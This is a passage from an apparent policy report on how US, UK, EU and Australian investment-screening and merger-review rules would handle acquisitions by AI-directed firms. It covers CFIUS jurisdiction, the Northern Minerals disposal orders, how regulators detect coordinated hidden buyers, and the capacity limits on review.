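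The third firm has a foreign charter and no owner. It cannot use the exception for American-owned companies, because it has no equity for Americans to own. It is therefore a foreign entity if its principal place of business is abroad. CFIUS's rules define this place as the main one from which managers direct the firm. If an AI directed the firm from a data centre in Virginia, with backup copies in Ireland, the firm might argue that its principal place of business was Virginia. That argument would be weaker if the firm had listed a foreign head office in its government filings. An ownerless company with a Delaware charter would probably be outside CFIUS's jurisdiction unless a foreigner controlled it by contract.

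The fourth is an American-owned firm that uses a foreign company's model. Whether the firm is a foreign person depends on what the foreign company can decide for it. If the firm's owners download the model, run it on their own computers and write its instructions, the foreign company has no continuing power over the firm. If a foreign operator hosts the AI, sets its goals and can overrule its budgets, the operator probably controls the firm by contract, which would make the firm a foreign person.

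Many cases would fall between these two. A developer may be able to change a model's behaviour through updates without having the right to make any particular business decision. The law firm Pillsbury says CFIUS's approach to control "eschews bright lines", so CFIUS could treat this as control. But foreign suppliers of ordinary business software can also change their products, and CFIUS would hardly want to treat all their customers as foreign. A more workable test would be whether the developer can direct or block the firm's purchases.

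If the foreign operator has control, CFIUS could review the firm's later purchases. Its authority to review the contract that gave the operator control is less certain. CFIUS rules treat a long lease as an acquisition if the tenant makes substantially all the business decisions, and a contract to run a company with AI is similar. CFIUS has not announced a decision on such a contract.

### The British law

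Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to domestic as well as foreign buyers. A buyer must notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that carries out specified activities in one of 17 sensitive sectors, such as defence, energy and data infrastructure. It must notify again before passing 50% and before reaching 75%.

Ministers can call in other deals if they suspect a risk to national security. This power covers companies in any sector, including stakes that bring only material influence, and assets such as land, equipment and ideas. In 2022 the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company, although the deal did not involve buying a business. A final order can impose conditions on an acquisition, prohibit it or unwind it, according to the UK government's *Notices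 of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022).

The British equivalent of the first firm would therefore have to notify the government of any purchase of power-station equipment makers whose work fell within the definition of the energy sector. It could still buy bakeries freely, because ministers can object only on national-security grounds.

### The new EU regulation

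The European Union adopted new screening rules, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), on 17 June 2026. The regulation entered into force on 16 July, but most of it will apply only from 17 January 2028. Until then, the weaker 2019 regulation remains in place.

The new EU rules oblige every member state to screen foreign investments and to require advance approval for certain targets. These include companies that work on military goods, semiconductors, quantum technology or certain kinds of AI, as well as critical operators in transport, energy and digital infrastructure. National governments will still make the decisions, as A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* points out.

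A foreign investor is a person without EU nationality or an entity organised under the law of a country outside the EU. The regulation also covers purchases through an EU company that such an investor controls. It excludes shares bought purely as a financial investment, but it can cover an investor that gains real influence through contracts or as an important supplier. The investor must also provide capital, so an AI operator that signs a management contract and invests nothing may fall outside the regulation. Member states can decide whether to screen new facilities.

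The table applies the British and EU rules to the four buyers, with a British or EU firm in place of the American one. It assumes that the target is in a sensitive sector and that the buyer gains enough influence.

| AI-directed buyer | United Kingdom | European Union from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic owners | Reviewable | Not reviewable under the regulation |
| Foreign owners | Reviewable | Reviewable, though a domestic company with scattered foreign owners may escape |
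| No owner, foreign charter | Reviewable | Reviewable, wherever the AI runs |
| Domestic owners, foreign company's model | Reviewable | Reviewable only if the foreign company controls the buyer |

The EU's rules are simpler than CFIUS's for a buyer with no human owner, because a foreign charter is enough to trigger screening. If officials cannot identify a human beneficial owner, the regulation lets them complete the form by naming the highest company they can find in the ownership chain, though they still have no person to question.

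### Cosco's stake in a Hamburg terminal

The EU regulation lets member states set their own percentage thresholds. Germany's handling of a Chinese investment shows how a threshold can determine how a deal is structured. In September 2021 Cosco, a Chinese state-owned shipping group, agreed to buy 35% of Tollerort, a container terminal in Hamburg. Several German ministries opposed the sale, but Chancellor Olaf Scholz wanted to allow a smaller investment.

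In October 2022 the German government forbade Cosco to take 25% or more of the Tollerort terminal, the level at which screening then applied. It also denied Cosco any veto over strategic decisions and any right to appoint managers. In early 2023 the authorities classified Tollerort as critical infrastructure, which lowered the screening threshold to 10%. The government examined the deal again and in May 2023 approved a stake of 24.99%.

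The ban on vetoes and appointments probably limited Cosco's influence more than reducing its stake by ten percentage points did. A buyer that proposed 24.99% from the start, without unusual rights, might have avoided a review under the 25% threshold. An AI-directed firm could do this many times. If it bought 24.99% of each of twenty equally valuable terminals, it would own nearly as much as if it had bought five outright. A 10% threshold would make these purchases subject to review, but it would also cover more investors with little influence.

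### How often governments intervene

CFIUS accepts full notices and shorter filings called declarations. Most filings are voluntary, but some investors in critical technology and some investors with links to a foreign government have to file. The table compares CFIUS's caseload, from its annual report for 2025, with the British figures in Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026).

| | CFIUS, 2025 | UK, April 2025 to March 2026 |
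|---|---|---|
| Filings | 207 notices and 140 declarations | 1,324 notifications |
| In-depth reviews | 114 investigations | 60 call-ins |
| Cleared with conditions | 15 notices | 8 deals |
| Prohibited | 2 | 1 |

The American figures overstate the number of separate deals, because companies withdrew 61 notices and filed 51 of them again. CFIUS cleared 92 of the 140 declarations and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. It also stopped more deals than the two it prohibited. According to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025* (2026), buyers abandoned another seven notices because of CFIUS's concerns or because they would not accept its conditions.

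Buyers with British links accounted for 72% of the notifications that the UK government accepted, 52% of its call-ins and five of its nine final orders. Britain therefore regularly uses its power over domestic buyers. But three of the orders involved Chinese links, two involved German links and two involved American links. Including the five British links, that makes twelve links for nine orders, so some of the "British" buyers probably had foreign investors too. The figures do not show how often ministers restrict a buyer with only British owners.

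### Counting a buyer's earlier purchases

Screening law goes further than merger law in letting officials consider a series of purchases. President Biden's *Executive Order 14083* (September 2022) directs CFIUS to consider a foreign buyer's multiple acquisitions in one sector or in related technologies. The concern is that small investments may "cede, part-by-part" American control of a sector. CFIUS can ask the Commerce Department to analyse recent purchases and who controls the industry. CFIUS's report for 2025 still lists the order among its guidance.

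The White House's *President Biden Signs Executive Order to Ensure Robust Reviews* (2022) explains that buying one company in a sector may pose a fairly low threat, while buying several poses a much higher one. If a foreign AI-directed firm had bought nine small makers of battery materials, CFIUS could object to its purchase of a tenth because of the first nine.

But the order leaves CFIUS's jurisdiction unchanged, so CFIUS still could not review the same ten purchases by an American-owned firm. CFIUS also cannot normally reopen a deal it has cleared, so it might stop the tenth purchase but leave the firm with the first nine. The order does little about a firm that buys unrelated businesses, because it concerns series of purchases within a sector or related sectors.

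The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* lists foreign citizens' control of domestic industries and commercial activity among the statutory factors CFIUS is to consider. This broader factor is the closest US screening law comes to addressing aggregate concentration, although CFIUS would still have to connect that control to national security.

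From 2028 the European Commission will be able to issue an opinion to all member states if two or more foreign investments could together harm security. The investments need not have the same buyer, since the regulation mentions different investors that present similar risks. The Commission could therefore consider the combined risk of purchases by a hundred foreign firms that run on the same AI model, even though US merger law would treat those purchases as unrelated. Member states must give the opinion due consideration but do not have to follow it.

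### AI direction as a reason to review

CFIUS can already take AI direction into account if the buyer is foreign. Executive Order 14083 directs CFIUS to consider a buyer's commercial and other ties to third parties that might threaten security. The developer of the buyer's AI could be such a third party. If a French-owned firm used a model that a Chinese company hosted and updated, CFIUS could ask whether the Chinese company would gain access to the target's data or influence over its operations. It could make its approval conditional on American hosting or, if the target owned a power station, on a human deciding who may access the station's control system.

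British ministers could ask the same questions about a domestic buyer. The EU regulation lists an opaque ownership structure as a risk factor and defines the term to include cases where it is unclear who controls a company. This fits many AI-directed firms, though the drafters seem to have had nominees and layers of shell companies in mind.

Congress would have to change the law before CFIUS could review an American-owned buyer on the grounds that an AI directs it. Security is a reasonable argument for such a change in a few sectors. If one AI operator ran thirty American water companies, a faulty update or a hack could disrupt all of them, whoever owned the shares. The argument does not extend to businesses such as bakeries, and using national security to limit their accumulation would stretch the term.

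Critics of wider screening object to its cost and unpredictability. The law firm Cadwalader predicted in the National Law Review that the order's factor on incremental investments would cause more uncertainty than its other new factors. An investor making one small purchase might face extra scrutiny because other companies from the same country had already invested in the industry. A rule that grouped buyers by AI model could create the same problem, since a firm cannot know what other users of its model are buying.

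Screening decisions can also depend on politics. President Biden blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying US Steel in January 2025, and President Trump allowed the purchase five months later, after the companies agreed to give the government special rights over US Steel. If officials could review every AI-directed buyer, they could use that power to protect a favoured company from competition.

In Britain, restrictions followed only 0.4% of notified acquisitions, according to Clifford Chance, which thinks the growing number of filings strengthens the case for reform. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that the government proposes to narrow compulsory notification for AI and widen it for data centres. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, so a similar American law might produce around 10,600 filings a year, roughly thirty times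 as many as CFIUS received in 2025. The low rate of intervention is a good reason to keep any new duty to notify narrow, though it does not prove that the other filings were useless, because such a duty may deter risky buyers.

Congress could limit the filing duty to AI-directed purchases of critical infrastructure and exempt buyers in which an informed human had the power to cancel the deal. This would bring some American-owned firms under review without requiring a filing from every company that uses AI to look for acquisitions. A firm could still accumulate shops, farms and warehouses without limit, as long as it avoided sensitive sites.

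## How screening authorities find hidden and gradual purchases

Most foreign buyers do not have to tell CFIUS about a purchase, so its officials also search for risky deals that nobody reported, which lawyers call non-notified transactions. CFIUS can review such a deal years after it closes, but officials first have to notice the purchase and recognise that the buyer is foreign. If several buyers are working together, officials also have to find the connection between them.

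### Where the leads come from

According to CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025, other government agencies refer deals to it, and members of the public send tips. Officials also use intelligence reports, news coverage, notifications from Congress, buyers' own disclosures and commercial databases. In 2024, President Biden stopped a planned cryptocurrency mine near an Air Force base after a public tip exposed it.

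Officials then investigate a small share of the leads. In 2025 they identified thousands of potential non-notified transactions, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. The parties to two more deals filed after officials contacted them but before a formal request. In 2024 there were 98 investigations, 76 inquiries and 12 requests, according to A&O Shearman. Officials made 17 requests in 2020, eight in 2021, 11 in 2022 and 13 in 2023, according to earlier annual reports. A&O Shearman suggests that a company may sometimes do better to wait for a formal request than to file as soon as officials contact it.

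These numbers don't measure how many harmful deals officials missed. Officials could have made nine requests whether there were ten risky unreported deals that year or a thousand. The fall from 76 inquiries to 62 could mean that fewer buyers were avoiding review, that officials chose their cases more carefully, or that they searched less in a year when lapses in government funding interrupted their work.

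Statisticians have a way to estimate what a search has missed, using the overlap between two sources. Suppose tips reveal 30 risky deals and a database search reveals 40, with 10 deals on both lists. The tips found 10 of the 40 deals in the database, or a quarter. If they also found a quarter of all risky deals, the total is

30 × 40 / 10 = 120.

Officials would have found 30 + 40 − 10 = 60 of these and missed the other 60. But this estimate is reliable only if the two sources are independent. A deal reported in the newspapers is more likely both to prompt a tip and to enter a database, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. CFIUS does not publish the figures needed for the calculation. It could get a better estimate by investigating a random sample of unreported purchases each year, much as tax authorities use random audits to estimate unpaid tax.

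### Data tools and their limits

In 2025 the Treasury set up an Office of Research and Analysis, where scientists, engineers and data specialists help examine foreign investments. CFIUS has also been evaluating new software and datasets. Its report does not break down the 90 investigations by how they started.

The report also shows how incomplete commercial data can be. For a separate study required by Congress, officials searched PitchBook, a database of company deals, for purchases by investors from certain countries and identified 13 mergers and acquisitions in 2025. Ten had no published price, and Treasury staff could not find one elsewhere. The study also left out purchases that PitchBook listed as less than half of a company, so the same search would not detect an investor gradually building up minority stakes.

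US intelligence agencies check every year whether any country or company is following a coordinated strategy to buy American makers of critical technology. For 2025 CFIUS gave them a list of 166 transactions, and their conclusion is classified. This check could reveal a pattern of gradual buying, but only among deals CFIUS has already reviewed, so it would miss any unreported purchases by an AI-directed firm.

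### Northern Minerals

An Australian case comes closest to gradual accumulation by linked buyers. Northern Minerals, a listed company, plans to mine dysprosium and terbium in Western Australia. Both metals are used in magnets for weapons and electric motors, and China dominates their supply.

In 2022, Yuxiao Fund, a Singapore company, held 9.98% of Northern Minerals and asked to increase its stake to 19.9%. Australia's treasurer, Jim Chalmers, refused in February 2023. According to Dealreporter's *Inside Northern Minerals’ investor network*, Wu Tao, a businessman with large mining interests in China and Mozambique, ultimately controls the fund.

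Later in 2023 the board of Northern Minerals became suspicious of other share purchases and asked the government to investigate. Newell and Rauso report in *Northern Minerals’ China links ordered to sell down stakes* that the board wanted to know whether Wu and the fund were covertly increasing their holding despite the ban. In June 2024 Chalmers ordered five shareholders to sell 613.6 million shares, or 10.4% of the company, to buyers unconnected to them. In May 2026 he ordered six more to sell another 17.58%.

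The table combines the Australian Treasury's *Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers (Disposal of Interests in Northern Minerals Limited) Orders* (2024) with the later orders published in Northern Minerals' *Treasurer Issues New Disposal Orders over ~ 17.6% of NTU Shares* (2026). The 2024 percentages are approximate.

| Order | Shareholder | Share of the company | Date of purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
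| 2024 | Yuxiao Fund | 1.4% | 6 September 2023 |
| 2024 | Black Stone Resources | 2.8% | 6 September 2023 |
| 2024 | Indian Ocean International Shipping | 2.8% | May 2022 to March 2023 |
| 2024 | Ximei Liu | 1.7% | 6 September 2023 |
| 2024 | Xi Wang | 1.7% | 6 September to 25 October 2023 |
| 2026 | Hong Kong Ying Tak | 1.0% | 13 November 2024 |
| 2026 | Real International Resources | 6.5% | September 2023 to February 2025 |
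| 2026 | Qogir Trading & Service | 5.5% | September 2024 to January 2026 |
| 2026 | Chuanyou Cong | 1.4% | December 2025 to January 2026 |
| 2026 | Vastness Investment Group | 2.8% | 24 September 2024 |
| 2026 | Zhongxiong Lin | 0.4% | 24 September 2024 |

Several of these purchases were too small to attract a review on their own. Australian law addresses this by combining the holdings of "associates". The Australian Treasury's *Concise statement* (2025), filed in a later court case, explains that Chalmers treated Indian Ocean as an associate of Yuxiao Fund. Their combined stake was 12.82% (9.98% + 2.84%), above the 10% level that allowed him to review Indian Ocean's purchases. A similar rule could cover a group of AI-directed firms, but officials would have to show the firms were associates.

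Indian Ocean responded to the 2024 order by transferring its shares to Jing Tian, its only director and shareholder. She transferred them back a week later, and a week after that Indian Ocean transferred them to her again. In January 2026 the Federal Court ordered the company and Tian to pay A$14 million in penalties. This was the first case a treasurer had brought under Australia's foreign investment laws since their introduction in 1975, according to the Australian Treasury's *Foreign investors penalised for breach of Australian laws* (2026). The penalties were more than twice the value of the shares, which were worth about A$6 million at the price of 3.6 cents each when Chalmers made the order.

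Other shareholders also seem to have passed on their shares. In November 2025, while preparing for talks with lenders, Northern Minerals reviewed its share register again, found further signs of possible breaches and referred them to the government, as it announced in *NTU seeks Court order to defer the 2025 AGM* (2025). The following April, Chalmers barred Hong Kong Ying Tak from voting or selling 361.5 million shares, or 3.8% of the company. He believed that three of the five shareholders in the 2024 orders had breached those orders by selling these shares to Ying Tak, according to *Northern Minerals says Australia blocks Hong Kong investor from voting* (Burton, Nair and Roantree, 2026). Together with the 17.58% in the May orders, government orders now covered about 21% of the company, twice the share the government had ordered sold in 2024.

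The six shareholders had until 2 July to sell. After the deadline most of the shares were still in their names, and Chalmers barred Ying Tak, Real International and Qogir from voting the shares they should have sold (Northern Minerals, *Federal Treasurer makes Interim Directions preventing voting*, 2026). By October the government was calling nationalisation of the company an option (China Money Network, *Nationalization Looms for Rare Earths Company Amid China-Linked Investor Dispute*, 2026). On 8 December Chalmers took Ying Tak, Real International, Qogir and Chuanyou Cong to the Federal Court (Котов, *Власти Австралии обратились в суд против четырёх инвесторов Northern Minerals*, 2026). He had limited the largest holders' votes, but not all the shares had yet gone to unconnected owners.

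Purchases continued during the investigations. Real International made its first purchase in the table on the same day in September 2023 as four of the shareholders covered by the 2024 orders, and it used the same British Virgin Islands address as Black Stone. Those orders left it out, however, and it kept buying until February 2025. Chuanyou Cong started buying in December 2025, after the company's second referral.

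### How the connections came to light

Northern Minerals noticed the suspicious purchases itself, and it had a strong reason to report them. It was seeking funding for its mine from the American and Australian governments, and it said an acceptable share register was critical to getting that funding. A family that sells its packaging company for cash has no such reason to investigate the buyer.

Some of the shareholders had also drawn attention by nominating four candidates for the board in 2024, including Wu. The other three disclosed experience that included running a pizza franchise, retail banking and managing a restaurant. Wu fell one percentage point short of election, and another candidate, Dong Yun, fell eight points short. In January 2026 Vastness requested a meeting to remove the company's chairman, but later withdrew the request. An AI-directed firm that wanted only to accumulate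 shares could avoid such contests.

Dealreporter then searched company records from several jurisdictions for links between the 11 shareholders and identified 25 people behind them. The sole director of Black Stone, a director of Real International and a former director of Ying Tak co-owned a Chinese mineral company. The former Ying Tak director was also the father of Dong Yun, who managed Ying Tak. But the only public link Dealreporter found between Qogir and the other targeted shareholders was Qogir's purchase of shares from Yuxiao Fund.

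China's foreign ministry objected that Australia was stretching the idea of national security and interfering with normal investment. This objection is harder to answer because the Australian government has published little about how it thinks the shareholders are connected. Secrecy may protect intelligence sources and trade with China, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials have grouped innocent investors with guilty ones. If officials grouped firms because their AI systems behaved alike, they would need to explain their reasoning more fully, since similar behaviour could easily be a coincidence.

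### Grindr, Jupiter Systems and Emcore

CFIUS's best-known cases have usually been easier because each had one identifiable buyer. In January 2016 Beijing Kunlun Tech, a Chinese games company, bought about 60% of the American dating app Grindr for $93 million. It acquired the rest by early 2018 and filed neither purchase with CFIUS. Kunlun, which was listed on a Chinese stock exchange, had announced both purchases publicly.

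CFIUS has not explained publicly how the case began. The danger lay in Grindr's data, which included users' locations, messages and, in some cases, HIV status. Kunlun agreed in May 2019 to sell the app, and an American-based investor group bought it in June 2020 for about $608 million. By then Kunlun had controlled Grindr for more than four years, and it made a large profit. Reuters reported before the sale closed that the winning bidder had ties to Kunlun, but CFIUS allowed the sale.

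In February 2020, the Chinese video-conferencing company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, a California company that makes equipment for video walls in control rooms. More than five years later, in July 2025, President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter within 120 days because of the risk that somebody could tamper with products used by the military and by operators of critical infrastructure. A&O Shearman cites the order as evidence that a buyer cannot assume CFIUS has lost interest in an old deal.

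In April 2024 HieFo paid Emcore, a listed American technology company, $2.92 million for its business designing and making optical chips. HieFo was a Delaware company founded by former Emcore managers. On 2 January 2026 Trump ordered HieFo to give up the business within 180 days, on the grounds that a Chinese citizen controlled HieFo and that the purchase could threaten national security. It is unclear whether either HieFo or Suirui has completed the sale it was ordered to make.

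The HieFo purchase was worth only about 2% of the $133.9 million reporting threshold in US merger law, so a low price does not protect a buyer from CFIUS. But officials had more reason to investigate it than most deals of that size, because Emcore had announced the sale, its chips had military uses, and the person who controlled HieFo was a foreign citizen. If an AI-directed firm with American owners had bought a $3 million bakery, officials would have had none of these reasons.

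### Share-disclosure rules

Screening officials can also learn about large shareholdings from the public disclosures that securities law requires. In the United States, an investor who passes 5% of a listed company's voting shares usually has to file a public statement. An investor who may seek influence must file within five business days and give its identity, the source of the money, the purpose of the purchase and any agreements about the shares. Passive investors can generally file a shorter form. The usual disclosure threshold is 3% in Britain and 5% in Australia.

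The US rule counts shares as held by anyone who has the power to vote or sell them, including under a contract, so it is better suited to AI-directed firms than the HSR Act. Suppose fifty unrelated companies each own 0.2% of an airline, and one AI operator has full authority to vote and sell all their shares. The operator would have to disclose a 10% stake even though it owned none of the shares.

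If the owners kept authority over their own shares and merely used the same software, the operator would have nothing to disclose. The companies would have to file only if they formed a group. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the rule, said in 2023 that investors can form a group without a written or express agreement, but not by independently making the same trades. If the companies' copies of one model separately decided to buy the airline's shares, the companies would probably not be a group.

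A 5% rule also misses small members of a hidden group. Nine of the eleven blocks of shares in the Northern Minerals orders were each below 3% of the company, although some of the shareholders also owned other shares. Australian listed companies can demand that a registered shareholder name the people with an interest in its shares, which helps if the company already has suspicions. American companies have no equivalent general power.

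Much of what an AI-directed firm might accumulate lies outside the US rule altogether:

- Private companies. The rule generally covers companies with publicly traded shares, because its purpose is to inform the stock market. A firm could buy a thousand private companies without making a disclosure.
- Debt. An ordinary loan carries no votes, even if the borrower depends on the lender and would have to accept its terms in a crisis.
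- Physical assets. County offices record who owns a warehouse, but the owner may be a company formed for that one building. Nobody adds the records together across the country.

Farmland is a partial exception. Foreign owners, but not American ones, have had to report it to the US Department of Agriculture since the late 1970s. In July 2025 the department and the Treasury agreed to share more information about foreign purchases.

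Disclosure filings are also easy for officials to search. In 2023 the SEC said its staff had used data analysis to identify company insiders and large shareholders who repeatedly filed late. It could do this because their reports were in a standard electronic form. A list of an AI-directed firm's purchases across many industries would be just as easy to analyse, but no law requires one.

### Clues to common direction

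Many of the clues in these cases came from human relationships. Some of these clues would be missing if AI systems made the decisions, while others might become stronger.

| Clue | Where it appeared | With AI-directed buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | HieFo's Chinese controller | No help if the owners are domestic; no individual to check if the firm is ownerless |
| Personal ties | Business partners and a father and son behind the Northern Minerals shareholders | No family ties between AI managers, and the owners may be strangers |
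| Shared address | Black Stone and Real International | Still possible, but company-services firms give one address to many unrelated clients |
| Timing | Four Northern Minerals shareholders buying on one day | Could be stronger if software acts at once, but easy to disguise with delays |
| Bids for power | Candidates for the Northern Minerals board | Absent if the firm only wants to accumulate |

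Bank records could still help officials connect firms that have different owners on paper, for example by showing that one investor supplied the capital for fifty AI-directed firms. But after the first few years, each firm might buy assets with its own profits, and officials would have to look back to its founding to find a common source.

AI-directed firms could also leave new kinds of records. A developer that provides a model over the internet knows which customer account sends the instructions and who pays for it. If fifty supposedly independent buyers receive their goals through one account, they probably have the same operator. A cloud company can likewise see whether one customer pays for the computers that run all fifty. The AI's logs would be the most informative, because they could show why it chose a target and whether it coordinated with other systems.

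Some of these records would not exist if the operator downloaded a model and ran it on its own machines. The developer would then see nothing, and officials would have to rely on bank records, equipment purchases or logs that the operator chose to keep. An operator that wanted to hide could also easily open a separate account for every firm.

Using the same AI model is weak evidence by itself that firms are linked, since unrelated firms often do so too. Suppose 10,000 companies buy small stakes in a year and ten of them secretly share an operator. If nine of the ten use a certain developer's model, but so do 30% of the other companies, a search by developer would produce nine correct leads and about 3,000 false ones. If six of the ten pay their AI bills from the same bank account, and only one in 10,000 unrelated companies shares that account, a search by payment account would produce six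 correct leads and about one false one. Officials would miss four of the linked firms, but they could realistically investigate the seven leads.

In late 2024, CFIUS gained wider powers to demand information about transactions that were not notified to it, including from companies that were not parties to them. It could try to use these powers to obtain records from an AI developer or a cloud company, but it would first need a reason to suspect a particular purchase by a foreign buyer. The powers would not let it search for domestic firms with a common operator.

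Routine access to these records would raise serious objections, because a firm's instructions to its AI can contain trade secrets and customers' personal information. A narrower rule could let officials submit a list of buyers and ask whether any of them share a controlling account or payer, without seeing the instructions. This rule would have helped little at the start of the Northern Minerals case, where the difficulty was knowing which shareholders to list.

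## Speed and capacity of review

An authority that has identified a buyer and has power over its purchase can still run out of time or staff to review it. A slow review hurts the buyer mainly when a standstill rule bars the deal from closing until the review ends, because each extra month delays the purchase and adds to the buyer's expenses. If no standstill applies, the buyer may already own the business and can buy others while the review continues.

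### The statutory clocks

A US merger filing usually starts a 30-day wait. If the agencies issue a second request, the companies must wait until 30 days after both have substantially complied with it. The law sets no deadline for complying, so the length of an in-depth investigation depends partly on how quickly the companies hand over their documents. The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* explains that if the agency takes no action by the end of this period, the companies may close the deal. (DOJ is the Department of Justice.)

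The table compares these periods with those for European merger control and for investment screening.

| Review | First stage | In-depth stage | Can the deal close during the review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merger control | 30 days | 30 days after both companies comply | No |
| EU merger control | 25 working days, or 35 in some cases | 90 working days, up to 125 with extensions | No |
| UK merger control | 40 working days | 24 weeks, or 32 with an extension | Generally yes, unless the CMA forbids it |
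| CFIUS | 45 days, or 30 for a declaration | 45 days, rarely 60, then 15 for the president | Often yes, at the buyer's risk |
| UK security screening | 30 working days | 30 working days, plus 45 if needed | Not if notification was compulsory |

Reviews often take longer than the legal time limits. Companies can spend months discussing a draft filing with the European Commission before the review period starts, and the Commission can pause it if the companies are late with information. At CFIUS, the review period starts again when a company withdraws its notice and files a new one.

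Lapses in government funding also affect CFIUS and merger review deadlines differently. CFIUS says its deadlines were paused for more than 120 days in total between October 2025 and April 2026. The longest pause, from 14 February to 30 April, happened because parts of one member agency, the Department of Homeland Security, had no funding. US merger waiting periods kept running during the government shutdown of October and November 2025. A shutdown therefore delays foreign buyers waiting for CFIUS but leaves merger officials less time to find problems.

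### How long reviews take

Second-request investigations that ended in the first half of 2026 took 9.1 months on average, according to *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) by Akin Gump, a law firm that advises merging companies. Investigations whose outcome the agencies announced averaged 9.9 months, compared with more than 12 months for most of 2025. The Justice Department averaged 8.0 months and the FTC 10.4. These averages include the time between a deal's announcement or signing and the filing, and they rest on few cases, since the firm's breakdown of outcomes covers only 16 investigations.

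CFIUS is usually faster. It cleared 67% of its 2025 cases in the first stage, counting declarations and full notices together. Notices it cleared after an investigation took 82.8 days on average, with a median of 91. These figures exclude days when the clock was stopped.

*M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026) discusses two European cases. It was published by ACT, a trade group for small technology companies that gets much of its funding from Apple and wants faster reviews. In the British case, the CMA opened its review of a merger between two business travel agencies, American Express Global Business Travel and CWT, in June 2024 and cleared it in March 2025. ACT complains that more than a year passed before the companies completed the deal in September 2025. But the CMA was not responsible for the six months after it cleared the merger, which the US Justice Department was suing to block until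 July.

ACT also praises the European Commission for clearing Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai in about two months. The companies announced the deal in April 2024, about eight months before the clearance, but much of the delay came before the Commission took the case from Italy.

### Buying during an investigation

An AI-directed firm that closed one unreportable purchase a week would complete about 39 during an average second-request investigation. If each cost $100 million, the firm would acquire $3.9 billion of assets in that time. It could do this even while under investigation itself, because a second request freezes only the deal it covers. While waiting for permission to buy a large bakery group, for example, the firm could buy 39 smaller companies in other industries.

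A firm can make purchases in quick succession. Edwards Lifesciences, which makes artificial heart valves, recently agreed to buy JenaValve for $945 million. The FTC alleged that 24 hours before signing, Edwards had completed its purchase of JC Medical, which was developing the same kind of valve as JenaValve. A court halted the JenaValve deal and Edwards abandoned it, but Edwards already owned JC Medical.

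Congress could extend the 30-day wait to small purchases, but unless officials used that time to object, the wait would do little to slow a firm that prepares many deals at once. The first purchase would close about four weeks late, and after that the firm could still close one every week. It would complete about 35 purchases in the same period instead of 39.

A standstill also restricts who runs the target before closing. In 2025 the FTC alleged that EP Energy, an oil company, had let its buyer and a company under the same management take over important parts of its daily business during the waiting period. The three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million. An AI-directed firm would risk a similar penalty if it installed its AI as the target's manager before the waiting period ended. This might be tempting, because connecting the AI to the target's systems could take only an afternoon.

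### What a tenfold rise in filings would do

US companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal 2025, of which 1,944 were eligible for a second request. The agencies opened initial investigations into 189 of these. Two of their 18 enforcement actions concerned unreported deals.

Larger deals get more attention. According to Ciani-Dausch and colleagues, 32 of the year's 41 second requests concerned deals worth at least $500 million. Only about 1.2% of the 347 eligible deals below $200 million received one. Small deals are often less harmful, so focusing scarce staff on large ones is reasonable, but it favours a buyer that grows through many small purchases.

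Cheap AI management could greatly increase the number of buyers and deals. The next table shows what would happen if filings rose tenfold and the agencies could open no more investigations than in 2025.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Ten times the filings |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible transactions | 1,944 | 19,440 |
| Initial investigations | 189 (9.7%) | 189 (1.0%) |
| Second requests | 41 (2.1%) | 41 (0.2%) |

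If the share of worrying deals stayed the same, about 410 would merit a second request. The agencies could issue only 41, and the other 369 could close after 30 days. A standstill therefore protects the public only if the agencies have time to review the filings.

The merger boom of 2021 was a milder version of this test. Filings rose from 1,637 in fiscal 2020 to 3,520 in fiscal 2021, while second requests rose only from 48 to 66. The share of eligible deals that received one fell from 3.0% to 1.9%, then to 1.6% the following year. The agencies can do more in-depth reviews when filings rise, but they did not keep up with this increase. They did not necessarily miss harmful mergers, because low interest rates may have encouraged many harmless ones.

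Faster investigations would free some capacity. If the agencies open N investigations a year and each lasts T years, the number open at any time is about N × T. With 41 investigations of 9.1 months each, that is

41 × 9.1 / 12 ≈ 31.

Officials would have to finish each review in about 28 days to handle 410 a year with no more than 31 open at once. Companies now usually need longer than that just to produce their documents.

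At the lowest fee of $35,000, another 18,000 filings would also raise about $630 million, nearly as much as Congress gave the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division together in 2024. Congress would still have to let the agencies spend the money, and new lawyers would need time to learn the work.

### Fewer staff and narrower requests

The antitrust agencies have recently been losing staff. *Antitrust Lawyer Migrations*, by the law firm Steptoe, cites estimates from outside the agencies that at least 86 lawyers and economists have left the Antitrust Division since the start of President Trump's second term, and that the FTC has lost around 60. Lawyers interviewed by the news service ION Analytics also described departures at every level of the division. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Top Antitrust Litigators Exit After Ticketmaster Accord* (2026) reported in April that the division's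 top litigator and three senior trial lawyers were leaving, some of them angry about a surprise settlement with the concert company Live Nation.

The division has also lowered its requirements for applicants. Its former chief presented this as an opportunity for young lawyers, according to Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant*.

Meanwhile the workload has grown. Robinson puts the preliminary count of filings for fiscal 2026 at 2,555. Even if the final count is 4.5% lower than the preliminary one, as it was in 2025, filings will have risen by over a fifth from the year before.

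On 23 July 2026 the Justice Department announced a return to targeted second requests, in which companies first hand over the documents most likely to settle the matter. Under its model agreement, officials offer a meeting within 21 days of receiving these documents and say within another 14 days whether they will close the case, narrow the request or demand everything. The law firm Morrison & Foerster, which represents merging companies, points out that the 35 days start only once both companies have handed over all of these first documents. The extra step could lengthen the review of a complicated deal.

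If the case continues, companies that sign the agreement promise not to close the deal for 60 days after complying in full, twice the statutory period. They also promise to wait until ten days after a court's final judgment if the department sues. But signing is voluntary, and Morrison & Foerster say the old process had become so burdensome that more companies were complying without an agreement, which left officials only 30 days.

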